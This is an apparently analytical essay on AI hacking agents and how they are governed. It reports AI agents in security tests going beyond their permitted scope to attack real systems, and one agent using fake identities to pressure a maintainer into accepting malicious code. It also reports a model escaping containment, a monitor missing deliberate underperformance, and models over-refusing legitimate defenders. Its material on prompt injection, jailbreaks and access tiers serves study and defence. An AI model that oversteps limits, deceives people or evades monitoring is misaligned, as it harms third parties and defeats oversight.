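Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* says that no model in the summer's incidents had decided on its own to attack random targets, because researchers had given the models realistic tools and asked them to hack. This describes the setting fairly, but METR's findings make it less reassuring. The agents seem to have attacked their target for information that would help their scores, so the target was not random. Agents in AISI's tests had also taken shortcuts, but these agents attacked another company's computers to take theirs.

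During the summer, Anthropic reported that Claude had reached real systems in security tests. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of this happened during ordinary internal use, so the problem also affects agents that nobody has told to attack.

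Anthropic judged the effects minimal. But in one case from July, an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's staff had marked the tip as spam, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The delay matters more than the tip, because the owner of an affected system can't check for damage until someone tells them there may be some.

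Google's Gemini was involved in a similar case. Martin lists Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the developers whose models reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Meta confirmed that its model had breached another organisation's systems. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Like the criminal attacks that the NCSC describes, these incidents mostly depended on weaknesses that the systems' owners could have fixed.

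AISI disclosed its own incident on 4 August. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions during the institute's cyber tests, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer noticed that the code was malicious and refused.

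AISI had not asked the agent to deceive anyone, and said this was the first time it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". It did not name the model, but OpenAI has said that its two cases involved no such deception, which suggests the model was Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, notes that AISI's report identified human review as critical to limiting the damage. The NCSC then published guidance on managing the risks of AI agents.

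That refusal is encouraging, but it was partly luck. A tired maintainer, or one with less time to read the code, might have approved it, and then everyone who installed the project's next version could have received it. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in the test and may have been an unpaid volunteer. Even a failed attempt at persuasion in a public project takes up somebody's time and can damage their trust, which would not happen if the target were a planted flag.

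These incidents, like the criminal ones, don't establish a rate. Nineteen actions in 100 test runs would be a much higher rate than nineteen in 100,000. Apart from METR's investigation, most of what is known comes from the organisations that ran the tests, which also judged how serious the consequences were. They deserve credit for publishing, but outsiders would need the records of the runs to confirm those judgements.

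### Weaknesses in the red-team tools themselves

Anyone who runs one of these agents also takes on a risk. In June 2026, Pasquini and colleagues published a security analysis of the 12 popular open-source agents whose common design they had described. They assumed an adversary who controls only the system the agent is sent to attack, and who knows nothing about the person running the agent or which agent it is.

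That was enough to turn all 12 agents against their operators to some degree. The adversary could make each agent run malicious code in its worker, the part that executes commands. For 11 agents, the attack also exposed secrets, such as the keys through which the operator pays for its AI model, and let the adversary keep control after the worker was reset. For ten, the damage could spread to the operator's own machine. The two exceptions were Strix and ARTEMIS, the system that had competed against ten professionals.

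The weaknesses are of two kinds. The first is that agents treat what they read as reliable. An agent has to read a target's files and replies to do its job, and the target's owner can prepare them to mislead it. The researchers succeeded almost every time, even with the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second kind is in the scaffold. Many of the tools separate their parts poorly and give them more access than they need, so control of one part leads to control of the others. Three of the 12 tools have no isolated environment and run commands directly on the operator's machine.

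Careless installation does not explain the results, because Pasquini and colleagues switched on every optional protection they could find, changed the default passwords and assumed that operators would clean the worker after each job. A busy red team may take fewer precautions. The analysis covers the versions available at the time, and developers may have fixed some of the problems since. The researchers work for Cracken, a security company that may benefit from interest in the subject, although that wouldn't make the flaws less real.

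A legitimate red team faces the most danger when an intruder is already inside the network it is testing. The intruder controls part of the target and could use the agent to reach the tester's machine, which may hold findings and login details from other clients. The intruder could also direct the agent at an unauthorised target, and the attack would appear to come from the security company. Clients should probably ask where the agent runs and what else is on that machine.

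Criminals face the same risk. The 12 tools include PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon, four of the six frameworks that the NCSC names. Pasquini and colleagues have released BlackSea, a program that uses deception to defend systems against attacking agents. It could make attacks riskier for people who run these tools without understanding them, but it would also make tests riskier for authorised testers who had not been warned about it. A criminal using a rented or stolen server also has less to lose than a company using its own.

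Pasquini and colleagues propose designing the tools as if the model might do anything, and limiting what it can reach, because they don't expect anyone to make the models impossible to fool. They point out that the same limits would help even without an adversary, since an invented fact or a bad plan can lead an agent to the same destructive act as deliberate manipulation. In AISI's case, nobody outside had manipulated the agent that wrote to the maintainer.

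## Who may use these agents, and under what controls

Pasquini and colleagues propose limiting what an agent can reach, regardless of what the model tries to do. Developers also train models to refuse attacks and vet customers who want fewer refusals. Testers set rules for each test, and the law punishes people who enter systems without permission. Each control restrains only some of the people who run offensive agents, and several stop working once a capable model is free to download.

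### Refusals, filters and monitoring

A developer can control how people use a model through its own service. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users send and what the model returns, and monitor accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) reports that at launch, Astra would review and patch code but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits.

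SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI has a benchmark for how often models refuse advanced security tasks. But a model with a high refusal rate may still comply with a skilled attacker's requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an AISI test in which experts found one jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

Filters also block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, leading US models refused to process the attacker's data, according to SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The record of an attack contains much of the same text as the attack itself, so a filter that checks only the text will have trouble distinguishing an investigator from an intruder.

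A monitor may step in too late to prevent damage. OpenAI added one to Astra that can pause or end suspicious activity, but Gooding notes that it runs alongside the model's work rather than ahead of it, and that its coverage varies between products. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also miss behavior they are meant to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to hide deliberate underperformance, this kind of monitor caught less than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another. Those tests did not cover hacking, so the figures may not apply to it.

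### Vetted access

A filter can't identify the user, so developers have started to verify who their users are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's shift in April from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic now both run programmes with several tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work |
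|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and sorting vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
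| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, such as power grids |

Approval reduces refusals but does not remove them all. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and only Red users get fewer refusals. Red users need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. The relaxed mode stays off until an approved user switches it on, which should prevent some accidents. OpenAI's setup instructions require an individual who wants Blue to be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating malware or running destructive or unauthorised tests.

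Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets a target of two days for decisions on Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A company's in-house red team must document its security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. At every tier, it bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage and mass destruction of data, and it normally keeps users' data to look for misuse.

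An outside testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a professional accreditation or just one recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue, though Anthropic says that meeting a criterion does not guarantee approval. A CVE credit used to be decent evidence of skill, but it is weaker evidence now that agents find new flaws for a few dollars.

These checks cover the applicant much better than the target. A developer can verify a company's registration and its testers' certificates, but it mostly has to take the company's word that a network's owner has agreed to a test. An approved tester who attacks a network without the owner's permission breaks the programme's terms and probably the law, but the model may well assist anyway. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

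Stolen access is a more practical worry. Criminals who use Artex already steal the keys to AI models, and Pasquini and colleagues showed that a hostile target can extract them from most red-team agents. A key stolen from a vetted red team would be worth more than an ordinary one because the model would refuse fewer requests made with it. The developers seem to have anticipated this. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface only from approved network addresses. Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers to turn off such keys in its developer console, and will extend this requirement to Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

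### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The Next Web reports that Anthropic added another 150 organisations in June.

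Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws by the time of the announcement, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The restriction let defenders work on such flaws before attackers could use the same model to look for them.

But this head start was short. On 6 October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members to Specialized Access and offered newer Mythos models at all three tiers. An independent researcher who passes an identity check can therefore use a Mythos model for defensive work, six months after Anthropic limited an earlier one to about 50 organisations. The researcher still gets stricter filters than a red team does.

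Anthropic also sells the results of a model's work without giving the customer control of the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest patches. This is a stronger limit than a refusal, because the customer cannot direct the model at a live network. A customer could still presumably submit someone else's open-source code and keep the list of flaws.

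### Controls on the test itself

Before a test, the owner of the target normally signs a document that lists the systems the testers may attack, the dates and the permitted methods. The document binds the testers and protects them from prosecution while they stay within its terms. The testers then need some way to keep the agent within those terms.

The simplest way to keep an agent within its task is to tell it what it may not do. AISI tested this by giving Astra difficult hacking challenges with a simulated internet. According to Gooding, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when the instructions prohibited it.

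Adding one instruction cut the rate thirtyfold, which is a very good result, but the remaining 0.4% still matters to anyone who runs many agents. The OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in used 1,200 agents. If each had an independent 0.4% chance of leaving the task, about five would do so, and the chance of at least one doing so would be about 99%. AISI chose tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, which probably raised the rate. Astra also often suspected it was in a simulation, which may have changed its behavior.

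Telling the agent to get permission isn't a reliable substitute. In a set of runs that AISI had selected as likely to go wrong, Astra tried to ask in 81%, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. A person has to be there to answer, and the agent must be unable to continue until they do.

Isolation works without the agent's cooperation, but only if people set it up correctly. OpenAI (2026) describes a test at Irregular in which the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The target's invented name matched that of a real website, and a model broke into the real one. An instruction that is wrong about the environment can be worse than no instruction. In this case, the testers had told the model it was offline, so it had good reason to think the site was part of the exercise.

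The instructions for AISI's July test had a different gap. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but didn't explain what they could do on the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause of the unsanctioned actions.

How long a stray agent keeps going depends on logs and alarms. AISI began that evaluation on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. An alarm that went off at the first contact with an outside account could have ended the test much sooner.

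### What the laboratories changed

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised on 7 August to recommend security controls to its outside testers, but didn't list them. Three days earlier, it said it would review how it and its testing partners agree on scope, decide on internet access and reduced safeguards, isolate tests, handle credentials, monitor runs, set conditions for stopping and report incidents. The recommendations probably resemble the controls OpenAI adopted for Astra, which include isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and extra monitoring.

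OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in its own research, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept many other jobs on hold until they met the new rules. Engineers rebuilt the network controls so that a single compromised program should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

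OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A rich company with a reputation to protect can afford that. The expense would be a greater burden for a penetration-testing firm on a fixed fee, and criminals have no reason to spend money on monitoring.

In August, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. An agent could therefore have run for an hour after it was first flagged. A response within an hour can interrupt a long network attack, but it comes too late to stop one that reuses an exposed password.

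A kill switch can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that one did not work when a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, training now runs offline, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem, which will now account for most of the delay.

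Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and Irregular paused its tests, added safeguards and began writing guidance on containment. The organisations whose tests went wrong made most of these changes voluntarily, and any of them could relax the rules later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major training run, but the company is still working on a framework for them.

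### Computer misuse and export law

Laws against hacking prohibit access without permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given, and obtain information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who know that their access is unauthorised. Both laws apply whether a person types the commands or has an agent do it. A red team can therefore legally run the same agent on the same network as a criminal, provided the owner has consented.

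A tester who acts in good faith but without the owner's consent has less legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy did not change the law, and the system's owner can still sue.

The statutes are hard to apply to stray agents because they depend on what a person intended or knew. Irregular's staff didn't mean to attack a real website and thought their models couldn't reach one, so a prosecutor would struggle with such a case. A claim that the testers were careless seems more promising. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 and still at an early stage, is closer to this kind of claim. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

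People who write attack tools can also be liable. In Britain, it is an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking without permission. The developer of a framework like Artex could argue at first that it was for red teams, but that argument would get weaker with each report of abuse the developer ignored.

Export controls apply to people who sell or send hacking tools abroad. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export rules for weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to control exports of systems for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", and of the technology for developing it. Security researchers objected that this could make it illegal to email a foreign company about a flaw in its product. In 2017, the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.

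The US version took effect in March 2022. A broad exception lets companies export most such tools without a licence, but it excludes certain countries and government customers. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

These rules probably do little to control AI agents. Both the international list and the US rules generally exclude software that is already public, so they don't cover a framework that anyone can download. They also target products specially designed for intrusion, which excludes general language models. A company that sells a finished offensive agent to foreign customers is more likely to need a licence than someone who posts similar code online for free.

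### AI laws and bills

The EU's AI Act binds the companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable ones must test them for serious risks, including with simulated attacks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is voluntary, but the EU law requires leading developers to have a policy of that kind (Fortune, 2026).

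Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the laboratories' internal evaluations. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting on the real world, though their developer had intended a closed test. A regulator could also argue that some of the models were already on the market.

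OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the EU law and a Californian one, reflects the distinction. It covers models that the company has deployed externally, but covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

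The United States has no equivalent federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It is a discussion draft. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced its outline on 19 November.
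- The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It relies on independent organisations for the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is the most relevant to stray agents, because the owner of a damaged website would no longer have to prove what the testers intended. But most of the bill would take 18 months to take effect, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

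A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model that is out of control, with fines of up to $20 million a day for failing to comply. CPO Magazine reports that the bill has been introduced in the House of Representatives. California, New York and Illinois have moved faster, passing bills that require developers to manage serious risks. Illinois would also require them to report critical safety failures within 72 hours.

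Nearly all of this legislation is about the companies that make the models. A group that downloads a framework and a model and uses them to attack a hospital would already break older hacking laws, and the new bills would add little to those laws in such a case.

### Open-weight models and downloadable frameworks

Refusals, filters, account checks and vetting all require the developer to control the user's access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run it on their own machine, where the developer can't monitor or withdraw it. Refusal training stays in the weights, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can often reverse it easily. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models, their safeguards barely hindered the tests.

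The remaining protection is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, but they lag by only months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

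OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind the best closed models, these abilities will be available without supervision between about January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation because nobody knows whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026. They could take longer, or a single release could close much of the gap.

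Low prices also help attackers. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was clearly weaker on the range, but for the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run it about 70 times, each time against a different company.

Attackers can download the framework that turns a model into an offensive agent, and withdrawing a framework has little effect after people have copied it, as the spread of Artex showed. Companies that host open-weight models could still act against customers who misuse the models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments set security requirements for these hosts as well as for developers. Such requirements could affect attackers who rent access to a model, but not those who run one on their own or stolen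 hardware. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the proposal, because it competes with the companies that release open-weight models.

The table sets out whom each control reaches as of December 2026.

| Control | Attackers | Authorised testers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, filters and account monitoring | Only on supervised models, and a jailbreak may get past them | Yes, with fewer refusals after vetting | Run them, but often switch them off to test a model's full ability |
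| Vetted access | Excludes them unless they steal access or deceive the developer | Yes, if they want fewer refusals | Set the rules and choose the users |
| Written permission and limits on targets | Ignore them | Yes | Yes, when they test their own models |
| Isolation, logging and a way to stop the run | Unlikely to use them | Yes, to a standard agreed with the client | Yes, mostly by their own choice |
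| Computer misuse laws | Yes, if the authorities can find and prosecute them | Yes, if they exceed their permission | Yes, but hard to apply when an agent strays by accident |
| Export controls on intrusion software | Cover some sales of tools, but generally not public code | Yes, with exemptions for disclosure and incident response | Probably not for general models |
| EU AI Act | No | Generally not, unless they also provide a model | Yes, though the research exemption is in dispute |
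| Proposed US federal bills | No | Mostly not | Would bind them, but none is law |

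## Should the same controls cover attack and defence?

"The same controls" can mean a single regime, identical rules or identical access. Under a single regime, one set of rules governs every use of an offensive agent but may treat users differently. Under identical rules, a hospital's hired tester and an anonymous stranger face the same limits. Under identical access, both get the same models and tools. Road law is a single regime without identical rules, because it covers ambulances and private cars but lets an ambulance go through a red light.

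### The argument for common controls

Attack and defence need many of the same abilities, which Shahriar and colleagues call a "shared capability space". A rule that restricted only offensive tools would have to separate them from defensive tools that do much the same thing.

The purpose of a request is also rarely clear from its wording. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests for the same actions on cloud storage, each with a different introduction. All three refused one and complied with the other. The researchers, most of whom work at Irregular, conclude that a user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced" from the request alone. An attacker can lie about the purpose, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did when it told Claude that its work was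 defensive testing.

Honest users, by contrast, can be refused more often when they say they are authorised. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests for help from student teams defending live systems in a US college competition. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation (for example, by saying that the user was on the defending team) and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded requests to remove the mention, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They seem to have reworded only requests that a model had already refused, so part of the drop may come from asking twice. The models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. But anyone can still claim to be authorised, so the claim is weak evidence that they are.

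The last premise is that permission doesn't prevent harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an authorised test, and so was the one that tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. Defensive work can do damage too. Martin quotes Chismon's remark that, for some board members, a failed defence that shuts down the company's systems is much like an attack.

On this argument, controls should depend on what an agent can do and is doing, rather than on the purpose its user declares. That supports a single regime for attack and defence, but not identical rules, because someone can check evidence beyond the request. Signed permission from a network's owner, for example, is much better evidence than a sentence typed into a prompt. The argument doesn't support identical access either, because if a capability helps attackers as much as defenders, that is a reason to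 be careful about who gets it.

The harm from authorised tests justifies a few rules that apply to both attack and defence. An agent that strays onto someone else's server does the same damage whoever sent it, so everyone who runs an agent should have to isolate it, log its actions and be able to stop it.

### Sorting requests by action

Anthropic already sorts requests partly by action. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, which is public and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5 use four categories.

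| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading security software, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
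| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of what it prohibits, such as testing whether they can get data out of a network. It blocks these actions anyway because the potential harm is so high. For penetration testing, it writes, "What separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context", meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. Sorting by action therefore narrows the problem, but somebody still has to check permission for the high-risk work.

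Linder and colleagues propose a finer classification that rates each request by how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Reading code for common flaws completes little of an attack. Also writing an exploit completes a meaningful part, and also finding targets and running the exploit against them completes nearly all of it. Each developer can then choose its own cut-off.

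Experts assigned these ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed. An attacker can also split an attack into many small requests that each look harmless, and a system that rates them one at a time will miss the pattern. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding controls that examine requests together.

### The burden on defenders

Critics object that attackers ignore rules, so equal restrictions fall mainly on defenders. Every request in Campbell and colleagues' study came from a sanctioned defensive exercise, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. The researchers counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so the share of flat refusals was lower. They warn that a person can rephrase a refused request, but a defensive agent might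 fail silently and leave the system exposed. They didn't test agents, however.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that safeguards fail against anyone who controls an open-weight model and that attackers who automate their work can profit even if very few attacks succeed. It concludes that defenders must develop their own offensive agents to learn how such attacks will work.

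The objection became a public dispute in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the public had been without Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

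Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the letter complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, wrote that the restrictions harmed defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers". Stamos and Moussouris both work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome as well as expertise.

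Their objection is right about laws and contracts, which an attacker can ignore. It is less convincing for a filter on a supervised model, because an attacker has to get past the filter or settle for another model. Criminals who use Artex steal keys to commercial models, which suggests they value those models. Open-weight models are still some months behind. Moussouris herself wrote in July that the cut-off had "inconvenienced" Chinese developers, although it did not slow them down.

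The objection is strongest when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also produce the report's one exploit demonstration. Withholding Fable 5 because of the report deprived defenders of a tool without giving them more time.

Controls should therefore restrict only what attackers can't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks works this way. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, would have been rated serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

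### Defenders first

Proponents of differential access want defenders to get the strongest tools before attackers have anything similar. In a Lawfare article, researchers who coined the term in 2025 describe it as a strategy to "tilt the cybersecurity balance" towards defence. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that qualified defenders at government agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors should have "verified, logged, and auditable access", with emergency admission during a major incident.

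A single set of controls can accommodate this position, even though it rejects identical access. The harder disagreement is over who decides which defenders get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how selective access gives AI companies part of that power. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle argues that restricting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

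Existing programmes partly support that criticism. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that large technology companies dominated the launch of Project Glasswing, while federal agencies and critical infrastructure appeared less involved. Lawfare adds that neither Anthropic's small group nor OpenAI's broader tiers came with a concrete plan for helping the organisations that need it most. The best reply is that a small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the hospital never uses the model, though someone there still has to install the fix.

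How much a head start helps also depends on how fast defenders can repair the flaws they find. Aspen Digital reports that models have found flaws faster and in greater numbers since April 2026, but that repairs have not kept pace. If a team had a six-month head start, found 1,000 flaws at once and could repair 50 a month, 700 would still be open when attackers got a similar model. That team would benefit more from extra engineers than from a better model.

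### The objection to export rules

Security researchers had a similar dispute over the 2013 Wassenaar rules on "intrusion software", which were meant to keep surveillance systems away from repressive governments. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research ...*, objected that the definition covered ordinary techniques, such as changing how a running program behaves. Developers use Microsoft's Detours library to do this when they patch and monitor software. The rules also covered tools that generate exploits automatically, which researchers use to decide which flaws to fix first. Bratus and colleagues faulted the definition for "equating techniques embodied in software with just one of its potential uses".

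Others agreed. The Internet Governance Project quotes Moussouris, who later served on the US technical delegation to Wassenaar, as saying "The definition is too broad". When the US government proposed its own version in 2015, Mark Kuhr of the security company Synack warned that penetration testing would face the costs and delays of licensing, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. The exemption for public information also gave researchers an incentive to make flaws public. RCE Security pointed out that they could avoid the controls by publishing a flaw, which would expose users before a fix existed.

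But many objectors wanted a better rule rather than none. EFF (2015), a digital-rights group, and others told the Commerce Department that it could write a narrow rule against surveillance technology without harming research. Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of its user or administrator, because surveillance depends on doing that.

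Their proposal regulates an action done without permission, so it supports basing controls on actions and counts against rules that depend on a technique or a loosely described capability. Governments can correct such rules, but slowly. *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (Grooten, 2017) reported the changes that protected this defensive work four years after the original rules. Developers would release several generations of AI models during a similar delay today.

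### What a filter's flag is worth

Most users of a popular model are not criminals, and this limits what any filter can show. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious users but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million users, it flags 990 of the 1,000 malicious ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 others. The share of flagged users who are malicious is

990 / (990 + 9,990) = 9%

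A developer that banned everyone the filter flagged would ban about ten honest users for each attacker. The filter is still useful because a flagged user is 90 times as likely to be malicious as an average user. A flag is a good reason to withhold a dangerous answer or investigate further, but not to treat the user as a criminal.

Developers can look more closely at flagged users by checking their identity and authorisation. Suppose 95% of the honest users pass this check, along with 20% of the malicious ones, who use false or stolen identities. The check then turns away about 500 honest users instead of 9,990, and 61% of the people it turns away are malicious. But it also lets in 198 attackers whom the filter had caught. Identity checks can therefore keep most defenders from being turned away, but developers should keep monitoring approved users because some may be attackers.

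The result also depends heavily on who applies. A programme that offers fewer refusals will attract attackers. If 1 applicant in 100 were malicious, half of the people the same filter flagged would be malicious.

Published figures suggest that real filters are less precise than the one in the example. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention, And Vendor Risk* cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's safeguards, including those for biology and chemistry, trigger in under 5% of sessions. If they triggered in 5% of sessions and 1 session in 1,000 were malicious, at most 2% of the flagged sessions would be malicious.

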